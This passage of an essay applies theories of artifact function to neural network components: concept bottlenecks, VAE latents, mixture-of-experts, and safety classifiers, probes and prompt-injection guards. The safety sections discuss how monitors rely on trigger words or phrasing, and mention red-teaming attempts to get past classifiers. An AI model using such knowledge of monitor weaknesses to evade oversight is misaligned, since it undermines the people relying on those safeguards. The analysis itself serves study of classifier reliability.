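Adding the requirements for the two single gloves gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding those for the empty parcel and the full pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no weights meet all four requirements, however much data we use or however long we train.

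The same proof applies to the imagined safety classifier's output head if the head receives only two such inputs. The head's probability *p* exceeds the blocking threshold exactly when its weighted sum exceeds some fixed number, so the head and the threshold together form a linear threshold unit.

The unit can still get three of the four parcels right. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5, it flags both kinds of single glove but also flags complete pairs. This is a reason not to count every correct output as performing the function. A head that blocks every request blocks all the harmful ones, but it doesn't detect harm, because detecting harm involves telling harmful requests apart from harmless ones.

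Adding two units solves the problem. One outputs 1 if the parcel contains at least one glove (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and the other outputs 1 if it contains both (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and flags the parcel if the result is above 0.5. Neural networks in general can therefore do the task, but the slot can't because it has room for only one unit. If warehouses kept buying single-unit checkers to pick out odd gloves, picking them out correctly would be a phantom function of those checkers, but an ordinary function of checkers with three units.

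Floridi and colleagues trace an artifact's inability to perform its function to its specification, design or physical implementation. A request to detect bad qi is an unattainable specification, and a glove checker with only one unit is a bad design. A failure to learn the right weights is harder to classify. In their example of ordinary software, a programmer chooses a method for computing a factorial and writes it in code. A network gets most of its method through training, which can go wrong even when the developers have chosen well.

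### Whether retraining shows that it could

Suppose some weights would let the head detect harm, but the training run didn't produce them. It is not obvious whether we should say the head never could detect harm.

One argument that the head never could detect harm is that its weights fix its output for every input, however many times it runs. Retraining changes the weights, so a head that detects harm afterwards is a different item in the same slot. Similarly, if a locksmith melted down a key that fits no lock and cast a working key from the metal, this wouldn't show that the old key could have opened anything.

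The usual definitions give this argument some support. Preston uses the phrase "structurally capable", Holm's *The Problem of Phantom Functions* describes a kind that is "structurally incapable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia refers to artifacts that are "constitutionally incapable". The shape of the teeth is the part of a key's structure that matters, and the weights play the same role in a network.

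Ferrario calls retraining a form of redesign. On Ferrario's criterion, two systems of the same kind are identical only if they do the same job, are subject to the same standards and have compatible levels of "trustworthiness". In a simple example, a system's level is 1 if its accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 if lower. A classifier that never worked and a retrained version that works would presumably count as different systems.

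But Ferrario also holds that retraining is part of the nature of AI systems, which supports the other side. A kitchen knife that the factory forgot to sharpen has never been able to cut anything, but we would call it unfinished or faulty, because sharpening is a normal part of making and maintaining a knife. If retraining is just as normal for networks, a head that needs another training run is more like the blunt knife than the useless key.

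A second argument on this side is that both Artiga and Preston define a phantom function as belonging to a kind of thing. If another run of the same recipe produces a head that detects harm, things of this kind can detect harm, even if this head can't.

However, "retraining might succeed" can mean either that suitable weights exist or that training could find them. The glove checker with three units shows the difference. To train it, we replace the sharp thresholds with the smooth squeeze of the output head, so that gradient descent has slopes to follow. Suppose the two added units start with the same weights and constants, and the final unit gives their outputs the same weight. They then affect the loss in the same way, so each training step changes them by the same amount and they stay identical. Two identical units can do no more than one, so the checker behaves like a single threshold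 unit, which can't do the job.

So suitable weights exist, but training from this starting point will never reach them. Random starting weights make the two units different, and training can then succeed.

The existence of suitable weights doesn't seem enough to show that a kind of network could do its job, since in the same sense every large block of marble contains a good statue. The better test is whether people could make a working example by the recipe they are copying, including the usual random starting weights. A better training method could therefore change what we say about a kind of network, much as a new repair technique could change what we say about the broken phone in Artiga's example. This is less strange for a kind than for a single phone, since we expect what people can make to depend on their methods.

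Preston's definition also requires that no example ever *will* be able to perform the function. If this covers only the examples people go on to make, developers could create a phantom function by stopping one run before the recipe would have produced a capable example. It is better to apply the requirement to whatever further runs of the recipe could produce.

Whether failed learning can produce a phantom function then depends mostly on what people copied. If the recipe has worked before, a failed head is a dud, no matter how many companies install it. If no run has worked but one could, detecting harm is an unperformed function of the recipe's products as a group. We could still call detecting harm a phantom function of the copies of one particular file, since none of them will ever do it, but we should specify that we mean the file.

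The evidence is also weaker than in the other cases. Four inequalities prove that a single threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or, whereas a hundred failed training runs only suggest that a recipe doesn't work, since one successful run would show that it does.

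## Network components that did not learn the job they were named for

Many parts of neural networks are named for a job. Researchers have checked whether the trained parts do those jobs. They have studied module networks, concept bottleneck models, variational autoencoders and mixture-of-experts models, which include many current language models. The parts fell short in different ways, and Preston's theory does not treat them all alike.

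### Modules named "find" and "filter"

A *neural module network* turns a sentence into a small program and runs it with trained parts called modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs in a picture, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two numbers are equal. The network's designers meant the *find* module to pick out all the dogs and the *filter* module to keep only the black ones. Such networks are appealing partly because a person can read the program and see how the network reached its answer.

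However, training often checks only the final answer and not which dogs *find* picks out, so the network can learn to answer correctly while *find* does something else. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in networks that judged whether a sentence about two photographs was true. An object detector drew boxes around things in the photographs, and each module gave every box a probability of belonging in its output. For 536 examples, experts marked the boxes that each module should have chosen.

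The researchers scored the modules from 0 to 1 on how well the boxes they chose matched the right ones, penalising both wrong choices and missed boxes. The best possible score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes drew no suitable box. One network got 71.2 per cent of the answers right, almost as many as a similar network without modules (71.7 per cent), but its modules scored only 0.11 overall, and *find* scored 0.12.

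Other modules can make up for a bad *find*. The *count* module in this network received the image as well as the probabilities from *find*, so it could learn to locate the objects itself. In one example *find* gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, and *count* still produced the right number. Sometimes *find* also takes over part of the job of *filter*. One *find* module picked out no llamas in a photograph that contained several, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was selecting only llamas that were eating.

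Subramanian and colleagues tried several fixes. They replaced the flexible *count* with simpler versions that did not receive the image as input, so that a correct count depended more on *find*. They also trained *find* and *filter* beforehand on pictures with labelled boxes, and removed the rest of the sentence from their input.

| Network | Correct answers | Score of all modules | Score of *find* |
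|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible *count* | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| *Count* that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Simple *count* that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The same, with prior training and hidden words | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The modules came closer to doing their jobs, but the networks gave slightly fewer correct answers. The improvement in the modules didn't help the networks with new kinds of sentence, and the network whose modules did their jobs worst tended to do best on those. In a similar network for questions about written passages, though, direct training of some modules raised the score on new kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

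On Preston's 2013 criterion, finding objects is plausibly the proper function of *find* modules. Researchers build these networks partly so that people can read the steps, and reading them makes sense only if *find* finds things. This is not a phantom function, because some *find* modules perform it fairly well, at least for common objects. The average score was 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. The module that scored 0.12 is therefore defective, like a corkscrew from a faulty mould. Millikan and Bamford would also call it defective, because its designers meant it to find things.

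Preston's 1998 view makes the verdict less certain, because it requires earlier modules to have succeeded at finding objects. Subramanian and colleagues report that earlier researchers had mostly looked at a few examples and not measured what each module did. If *count* also did that work in the earlier networks, success at finding objects can't explain why people copied the other modules.

### Units named after concepts

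A *concept bottleneck model* has a layer with one unit for each concept chosen by people. In a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays, one unit might stand for bone spurs and another for a narrow joint space. Later layers receive only these units' outputs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wanted a radiologist to be able to see which concepts the network had predicted and correct any mistakes to get a more accurate grade.

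For this to work, a unit must predict its concept correctly and pass on no other information. Koh and colleagues found that the units in a bird-identification model correctly predicted about 97 per cent of attributes such as wing colour.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested what else the units pass on. They trained x-ray models with only one concept unit, using each of ten concepts in turn, and compared each model with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. A unit that passed on only its concept should do no better than the true value. But when the whole network learned together, the typical error in the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. A single unit did almost as well as all ten together, which had an error of 0.42.

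Researchers call this *leakage*. It can happen because a unit outputs a number even when its concept is yes-or-no. Suppose the bone-spur unit outputs 0.9 for patients with spurs and severe arthritis, and 0.7 for those with spurs and mild arthritis. If we read anything above 0.5 as "yes", the unit is right about the spurs every time, but the rest of the network can still use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 to predict the arthritis grade.

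How the network learns makes a large difference. Koh and colleagues also trained models whose concept units learned first, without any information about the grade. In Margeloiu and colleagues' test, these models' errors were close to those of the true concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a unit's output. The unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour did not respond to the leg. They suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit these models. Another simple explanation is that Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes in the training data, so a unit could get "black wings" right by recognising a crow. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that units can learn to use the right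 parts of an image if the training examples do not always show the same concepts together.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain leakage and offer a way to stop it in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They point out that the usual loss penalises a unit for failing to predict its concept but not for carrying other information, so a unit could encode the entire image without penalty. They added a penalty for whatever in a unit's output cannot be predicted from its concept.

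On one simple set of images, the task was to identify an object's shape, and the object's horizontal position was not among the concepts. The concept layer of an ordinary model removed 28 per cent of the uncertainty about that position, beyond what the concepts revealed. The strongest penalty reduced this to zero, but also reduced accuracy from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent. The concepts alone did not determine the shape, so the ordinary model had needed the leaked information to identify it accurately. On more varied photographs, the penalty reduced leakage only a little.

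Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. On this view, leakage is harmless if correcting the concepts still improves the prediction, and developers can train for this by including in the training objective the loss computed with every concept set to its true value. But people usually correct only a few concepts. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, found that such training doesn't reliably prevent partial corrections from making predictions worse. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the loss made this much rarer.

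Low leakage does not show that a network uses its concepts properly either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several designs and measured almost no leakage in one called ECBM, because this model predicted its answer from the image and not from its concepts.

Reporting a concept is an ordinary proper function of these units, and they perform it well. If people choose these models so that they can correct the answer, allowing corrections is also a proper function. It is not a phantom function, because some designs achieve it. A unit that leaks so much that corrections do harm is therefore faulty, since units of its kind can work.

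The leak itself may also have a function. Among Koh and colleagues' three bottleneck designs for the bird model, the one whose parts all learned together had the lowest error, about 20 per cent instead of 24. If leakage explains some of this advantage, and the advantage explains why people copy the design, then passing on extra information could be a proper function on Preston's 1998 view, even though nobody intended it. Artiga would call it a marginal function, like the totem pole's effect on a group.

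### A latent variable that carries nothing

A *variational autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress its inputs and recreate them. Its *encoder* turns an input *x* into a probability distribution over a *latent variable* *z*, a short list of numbers. Its *decoder* is trained to recreate *x* from a random draw from this distribution. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built one for sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They wanted *z* to capture features of a whole sentence, such as its topic and style, while the decoder produced the words one at a time.

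Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the sentence *x*, and p(z) is the *prior*, a fixed distribution that is the same for every sentence. The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the sentence when *z* comes from q(z|x). The second is the *divergence*, the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z) over draws of *z* from q(z|x). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This term keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior, so that people can later generate new sentences by drawing *z* from the prior.

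Suppose the divergence is zero for every sentence, and let d(x) be the probability of the sentence *x* in the data. Then:

1. q(z|x) = p(z) for every *x*, because the divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same.
2. The overall distribution of *z* is q(z) = Σ d(x)q(z|x) = p(z) Σ d(x) = p(z), because the probabilities of all the sentences add up to 1.
3. The joint probability of *x* and *z* is d(x)q(z|x) = d(x)p(z) = d(x)q(z).

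The joint probability of *x* and *z* is always the product of their separate probabilities, which means that *x* and *z* are independent. The decoder can therefore learn nothing about the sentence from *z*. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*.

We can test for it by checking the divergence after training. Bowman and colleagues found that it went to zero in nearly all of their straightforward training runs. The decoder then worked as an ordinary language model, predicting each word from the words before it, and *z* was only noise.

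This happens partly because L(x) subtracts the divergence. Suppose *z* is a single number whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder shifts the mean to 1 for questions and −1 for statements. The divergence is then 0.5 for each sentence, so the shift raises L(x) only if it improves the decoder's predictions by more than 0.5. A decoder that already predicts words well from earlier words has little to gain from *z*. L(x) can never exceed the log of the probability that the whole model gives the sentence, so if the decoder could match the true probabilities of sentences without *z*, ignoring *z* would already give the best possible average.

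Bowman and colleagues therefore gave the divergence no weight at first and gradually increased it, to reduce the penalty for using *z* early in training. They also weakened the decoder by hiding some of the earlier words from it. With these changes the divergence rose to about 2, but the model still predicted new sentences slightly worse than an ordinary language model, with a total loss of 101 instead of 100. When they hid all the earlier words, the divergence rose to 15, and the model did clearly better than a language model that also couldn't see them, with a loss of 125 instead of 135.

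Collapse can also affect only some of the numbers in *z*. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) trained an ordinary model on handwritten digits and found that 16 of its 30 latent numbers had collapsed. Demisse's fix adds less noise to *z* than the amount used in the divergence term, which left only one collapsed. On handwritten characters, the same fix reduced the collapsed numbers from 13 to none, though the strongest setting made generated characters worse. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, instead add a loss that doesn't depend on a particular architecture.

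An older fix called *free bits*, which *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes, reserves a minimum divergence for each latent number. But a positive divergence does not prove that *z* carries information. Demisse uses a known result that the average divergence is the sum of two nonnegative parts, the information *z* carries about *x* and the distance between the overall distribution of *z* and the prior. If an encoder gave every sentence the same distribution, and that distribution differed from the prior, the divergence would be positive but *z* would carry no information about the sentence. Even if *z* does carry information, that information may not be about topic or style.

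A collapsed *z* has no system function in reconstructing sentences, because it cannot give the decoder any information about them. It can still have a proper function. People kept using latent variables in image models, where weaker decoders depended on them, and Bowman and colleagues adapted this design. If that counts as copying, the proper function of *z* is to carry information about the input, and a collapsed *z* fails to perform it. Millikan would add that *z* was supposed to capture topic and style because its designers intended it to.

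Posterior collapse also seems easier to blame on the design than most failures to learn. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives a threshold for collapse from the data, the decoder noise and the weight on the KL divergence, so developers can choose settings that avoid it.

### "Experts" that do not keep to a subject

A *mixture-of-experts* language model has many small networks, called experts, side by side in a layer. For each *token*, a word or piece of a word, a *router* scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights while using only a small fraction of them for each token.

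The name "expert" suggests that one expert handles law and another medicine, but it isn't clear how many designers intended that. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common expectation in the design of mixture-of-experts models that experts will divide the work by subject. It reports that DeepSeek added shared experts, which process every token, to handle common knowledge and leave the others free to specialise. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) distinguishes this expectation from the weaker idea that experts handle different parts of the data or different kinds of computation. The weaker idea is enough to explain why the models are efficient. Training doesn't usually label tokens by subject, and it commonly includes a loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, whatever the tokens are about.

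Designers wanted some division of labour, and at least some hoped for specialists. Commentators and the name "expert" seem to have contributed a lot to the idea that each expert has its own subject.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on exam questions from nine areas, including mathematics, law and biology. They listed the experts that the router favoured most in each area, then compared each pair of lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on either. This score is 0 if two areas share no experts and 1 if they share them all. It averaged about 0.87 in every model. Two lists of eight experts with seven in common score only 0.78, so the lists were nearly identical.

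This may overstate how much different subjects share experts, because Wang and colleagues generally recorded the router's scores at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions on law and physics can end in the same words. However, they did extend the test to ordinary web text. They also found that the experts common to all subjects mostly handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handle knowledge of particular subjects.

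For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. They argue that if each expert had one subject, its features should all fall into one group. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, fewer than the roughly 16.6 that random sorting would give. A single group is a rather strict prediction, since a medical expert might respond to both anatomy and diseases, which could be in different groups, but 11 groups is still a lot for one subject. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert specialises in several unrelated things at once, perhaps because unrelated topics rarely occur together and so interfere less with each other.

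Other researchers have found more specialisation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes most experts as specialists in narrow tasks, but some, mainly in the middle and later layers, come close to specialising in a subject. One is labelled "Patent/Legal citations". *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that, for every subject and layer it tested, some experts contained more than their share of the neurons specialised in that subject. These results are compatible with findings of less specialisation, because an expert can process more than its share of legal text while most of the text it processes is about other things.

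Developers can also train experts to specialise. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) used a special loss and gradually increased the number of experts per token. With two different kinds of router, this produced experts for recognisable categories of words.

Of the four cases, experts are the most widely copied but the least like fertility talismans. Demand for talismans depends on people's belief in them. Developers would still use experts if everyone learned that they don't specialise by subject, because experts let large models run with less computation. Specialising by subject therefore fails Preston's second condition, so it is not a proper function of experts in general, and it can't be a phantom function either. Dividing up the computation is a proper function of experts, and they perform it.

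On Artiga's theory, if designers intended their experts to specialise by subject, doing so could be a marginal function of those experts. A commentator's assumption that experts specialise this way would not give them that function, because a commentator has no control over them.

### What removing or changing a part can show

Researchers often study a component by *ablation*, which means removing it or replacing its output with something uninformative. They also intervene by setting its output to a chosen value. As Williams and colleagues point out, researchers often infer a component's role from how such changes affect the network's behaviour. These effects are evidence about system functions. If a network gives worse answers without a component, the component was probably contributing to them.

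Ablation can also reveal that a component contributes nothing. If we replace a fully collapsed *z* with a fresh draw from the prior, the decoder will do just as well, because *z* was already such a draw. Ablation would help us find out whether a *find* module whose boxes don't match the hand-marked ones still passes useful information to *count*.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They compare neural networks with zebra finch brains. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but finches with permanent damage to the same region soon recover. The immediate effect comes partly from the disturbance to other regions, so it doesn't show that the silenced region was producing the song. Similarly, when researchers remove part of a language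 model, later parts can partly compensate, so a small effect might mean that the removed part did little or that other parts took over.

Correcting a concept unit can mislead us in the same way. Suppose a bone-spur unit responds to shadows as if they were spurs, and another part of the network detects the shadows and lowers the grade to compensate. If a radiologist changes the unit's output to "no spurs", the other part still lowers the grade, which is now too low. Verghese and colleagues prove that harm of this general kind can be arbitrarily large, even in models that very nearly meet the conditions that were supposed to make leakage harmless. The worse prediction doesn't show that the radiologist was wrong about the spurs, or that the unit was doing something useful by reporting them.

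Even a perfect set of interventions would not show what a component is for, because identical copies of a classifier respond to every intervention in the same way, even when companies use them for different jobs. An ablation that changes nothing also doesn't show that a component has no proper function. Removing a car's spare tyre makes no difference to an ordinary journey, but the tyre is still for replacing a flat one.

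Interventions can still help test part of a claim about proper function. If the claim depends on the success of earlier *find* modules, intervening on the earlier networks could show whether those modules helped to find anything. To learn why developers copied them, we would have to look at what those developers wrote and did.

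## Safety classifiers that do something other than detect harm

Imagine a company trains a safety classifier that ends up flagging every request that contains a trigger word, such as "kill" or "bomb", and passing everything else. The developers test it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Trigger words appear in 450 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones, so the classifier gets 90 per cent of the requests right.

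The developers then run a second test, with 250 requests in each combination of harm and trigger words:

| Kind of request | First test | Second test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a trigger word | 450 | 250 | Flag (right) |
| Harmful, without a trigger word | 50 | 250 | Pass (wrong) |
| Harmless, with a trigger word | 50 | 250 | Flag (wrong) |
| Harmless, without a trigger word | 450 | 250 | Pass (right) |
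| Score | 90% | 50% | |

The classifier now does no better than chance, although nobody has changed it. It did well in the first test only because harm and trigger words usually appeared together there.

As with bug zappers, whether the classifier has a phantom function depends on which effect we mean. It stopped 450 harmful requests in the first test, so stopping harmful requests is not a phantom function. A better candidate is distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones when their wording doesn't reveal which are harmful. The classifier's verdict depends only on whether a request contains a trigger word, so it can't separate harmful from harmless requests among those with a trigger word or among those without one.

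However, we can't choose the effect freely. No corkscrew will ever pull a cork in a thousandth of a second, but doing so isn't a phantom function of corkscrews on Preston's criterion, because the way people use them doesn't require it.

A company that wanted only to block certain words could quickly write a list of them. Companies presumably pay to train and run a network because they expect it to catch harmful requests that a list would miss and to pass harmless ones that a list would block. A company that knowingly used a classifier only as a word filter would be a different case. But if most companies do expect more, then a proper function of these classifiers is to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the words alone don't reveal the difference. Whether this is a phantom function depends on what other classifiers of the kind can do.

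### What probes learn

A *probe* is a small classifier, much like the output head described earlier, that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model processes a request. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the language model has to compute these numbers anyway.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models. They trained each probe on one collection of harmless instructions and one of two collections of harmful questions. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8 per cent of new requests from the training collections, but between 0 and 43 per cent of requests from two unfamiliar collections that contained only harmful requests.

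A probe that passed every unfamiliar request would score 0 per cent on a harmful collection and 100 per cent on a harmless one, so a score below 50 per cent doesn't mean that a probe mistook harmful requests for harmless ones and vice versa. Most of the probes behaved roughly like this, passing between 79 and 95 per cent of an unfamiliar harmless collection. But one of them flagged about 10 per cent of those harmless requests and none of the requests in one of the harmful collections, which is worse than flagging at random.

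Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having a language model replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8 to 37 per cent of these requests as harmless. When the language model rephrased the same harmless requests, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes therefore seem to have relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests. Some of the replacements were in slightly odd English, which may also have contributed to the false alarms.

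The probes also reacted to trigger words, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On familiar collections, a much simpler program that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95 per cent, so a high score there is no evidence that a classifier responds to harm itself.

The requests contained the information the probes needed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time, even on the two harmful collections on which the probes had failed. This points to the mildest of the four grounds of incapacity, that these particular weights did not learn to detect harm.

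More varied training helps. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 collections with about 105,000 inputs in total and measured their *AUC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful input higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes on one Llama model had an AUC of 0.996 on test inputs from collections used in training, and 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested the probe on it.

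Part of this drop comes from probes recognising which collection an input came from. Most collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so this was usually enough to get the right answer. A separate classifier identified an input's collection 96.6 per cent of the time. Fomin also found that 28 to 44 per cent of a probe's most important features, depending on the language model, were shortcuts that depended on particular collections.

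An AUC of 0.912 is far better than chance, but it doesn't show that a probe detects harm when the wording doesn't reveal it. The trigger-word classifier has an AUC of 0.9 on the first test, counting ties as half, and 0.5 on the second. We would need to know how Fomin's probes perform on a balanced test.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each request telling the language model to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC by up to about 0.04 on datasets left out of training. Telling the model to use the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as telling it to use "malicious" and "benign". The real category names helped more only when the probe had to keep false alarms very rare. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

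### Guards that react to words

Developers also use separate models, called *guards*, that read the text itself. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined guards against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. Some of these guards worked much like the trigger-word classifier, because they had learned to flag text for containing words such as "ignore". Two advanced guards flagged a harmless sentence that contained that word. *InjecGuard* also introduced NotInject, a test made up of harmless prompts that contain such words.

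Many current guards do well on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares false alarm rates on prompts with one trigger word and with three. The rate rose from 1.8 to 10.6 per cent for a guard called Granite, and from 0 to 2.7 per cent for Llama Guard 4. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. A guard that never flagged anything would also raise none, but LLaDA-Guard performed strongly on other benchmarks too.

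The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent. A safety classifier therefore does not have to rely on alarming words.

The remaining false alarms often involve figures of speech. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a monitor flagging a request that used "murder" figuratively while asking for synonyms of "happy" for an essay. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports false alarms on harmless uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down".

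In other cases, the verdict should depend on who is speaking and why. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Two general-purpose language models flagged it, and a third passed it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged text containing certain slurs at high rates even when the speaker was reclaiming the slur.

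People also disagree about which requests are harmful. *GLiGuard* notes that many of its apparent false alarms involved debatable labels, including prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft that the benchmark counted as safe. Some of the failures in these studies may therefore be mistakes in the tests. "Detecting harm" is also an incomplete description of a classifier's function unless it specifies the standard of harm, since two companies that install the same guard may want different standards.

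Developers can train a guard to rely less on wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that guards respond partly to how bluntly a request states its aim. Karne also found that further training raised one guard's detection rate from 24 to 89 per cent on harmful requests that the protected model would have answered.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes training on pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The harmless request keeps the harmful one's topic and, where possible, its alarming words, but has a legitimate purpose. The training data therefore resembles the second test in the worked example.

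We can see why this helps by training a classifier whose only input is *h*, which is 1 if a request contains a trigger word and 0 otherwise. The weight and the constant both start at 0, so *p* is 0.5 for every request. The slope of the loss is the average of (p − y)h, and requests without a trigger word add nothing to it. If the developers train on requests in the proportions of the first test, the slope is

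[450 × (0.5 − 1) + 50 × (0.5 − 0)] / 1000 = −0.2

If they use the proportions of the second test, it is

[250 × (0.5 − 1) + 250 × (0.5 − 0)] / 1000 = 0

With the first set of requests, the negative slope makes the weight rise. Training continues until *p* is close to 0.9 for requests with a trigger word and 0.1 for the rest. With the balanced set, the weight stays at 0, and the classifier still gives 0.5 for every request.

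A real guard receives the whole request, so on balanced data it can lower its loss by using a feature other than the presence of a trigger word, but that feature need not be harm. For instance, if a single language model wrote all the harmless partners, the guard might learn to recognise that model's style.

### A classifier that works

Anthropic has built classifiers that are hard to explain as word filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two of them, one for users' requests and one for the main model's answers. The developers wrote a "constitution" that lists harmful and permissible kinds of content, and used it to generate training examples. They also used many harmless requests and answers to keep false alarms down.

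*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that protects against misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The successor evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. On real traffic it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, while the earlier system had a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent. The imagined trigger-word classifier flags 10 per cent of the harmless requests in the first test.

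A low refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a classifier works, since a classifier that never refused anything would have a rate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system. None found a method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

A classifier that relied on obvious words would probably have failed quickly, because people trying to get past it would avoid them. Together, the low refusal rate and the long resistance to attack are good evidence that the system detects this type of harm even when the wording isn't obvious. They don't show that it uses no shortcuts, or that a similar system would do as well with types of harm that are harder to define. But a classifier can perform its function without being perfect.

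Detecting harm is therefore an ordinary proper function of safety classifiers in general. The trigger-word classifier is defective if its developers copied a method that had worked before.

Wang and colleagues' probes are a less clear case. Suppose developers kept building probes for every sort of request from just one harmful and one harmless collection. Wang and colleagues tested 14 probes built this way, and none recognised even half of the requests in either unfamiliar harmful collection. This is some evidence that the method can't produce a general-purpose probe, although a better choice of collections might change the result.

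### Tasks that no system could do

Some detectors may have a job that no system of any design could do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reviews 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which failures of AI or other data-driven technology reportedly caused harm. Many were failures of design, testing or use. The paper also mentions a facial recognition pilot by New York's transport authority, which went ahead with the programme despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent. A system can evidently stay in demand even if it fails completely, but facial recognition does work in other places, so the pilot system malfunctioned rather than having a phantom function.

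Raji and colleagues put "impossible tasks" in a separate category. No AI system could ever perform these tasks, so critics should target the task rather than any one product. This category is close to Preston's definition of a phantom function, and it fits Baker's view that a failure is a malfunction only if success was possible.

Some of these tasks are *conceptually* impossible, because there is no plausible connection between the data and what the system is supposed to predict. For example, in 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a system that was supposed to predict from a person's face whether they were a criminal. Other tasks are *practically* impossible, because the necessary data does not exist. To predict crime properly, a police force would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, but it has records only of the crimes that people reported or the police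 noticed.

In terms of the four grounds of incapacity, a task is conceptually impossible when the property doesn't exist or the input carries no information about it. Practical impossibility doesn't quite match any of the four. When the task is predicting future crime, for example, the input might carry useful information and suitable weights might exist, but nobody has the correct labels to train a network or check whether it works. Raji and colleagues add that a task can be practically impossible for some developers and possible for others. Practical impossibility is therefore too weak for a phantom function, which requires that no example will ever be able to do the job.

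The category is also broader than Preston's in one respect, because it includes systems that nobody has copied. On Preston's account, a program that one group built to recognise criminals by their faces would be a failed prototype with no function if nobody else took it up. If many police forces bought copies and used them to choose suspects, recognising criminals would be a phantom function of the copies.

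Such a program might still predict arrests better than chance, because police may arrest people from some groups more often than others for the same behaviour. It would be like the network that learned to predict a feng shui consultant's verdicts. Its users could assume that because it predicts the labels well, it does the job they bought it to do.

### Emotion recognition

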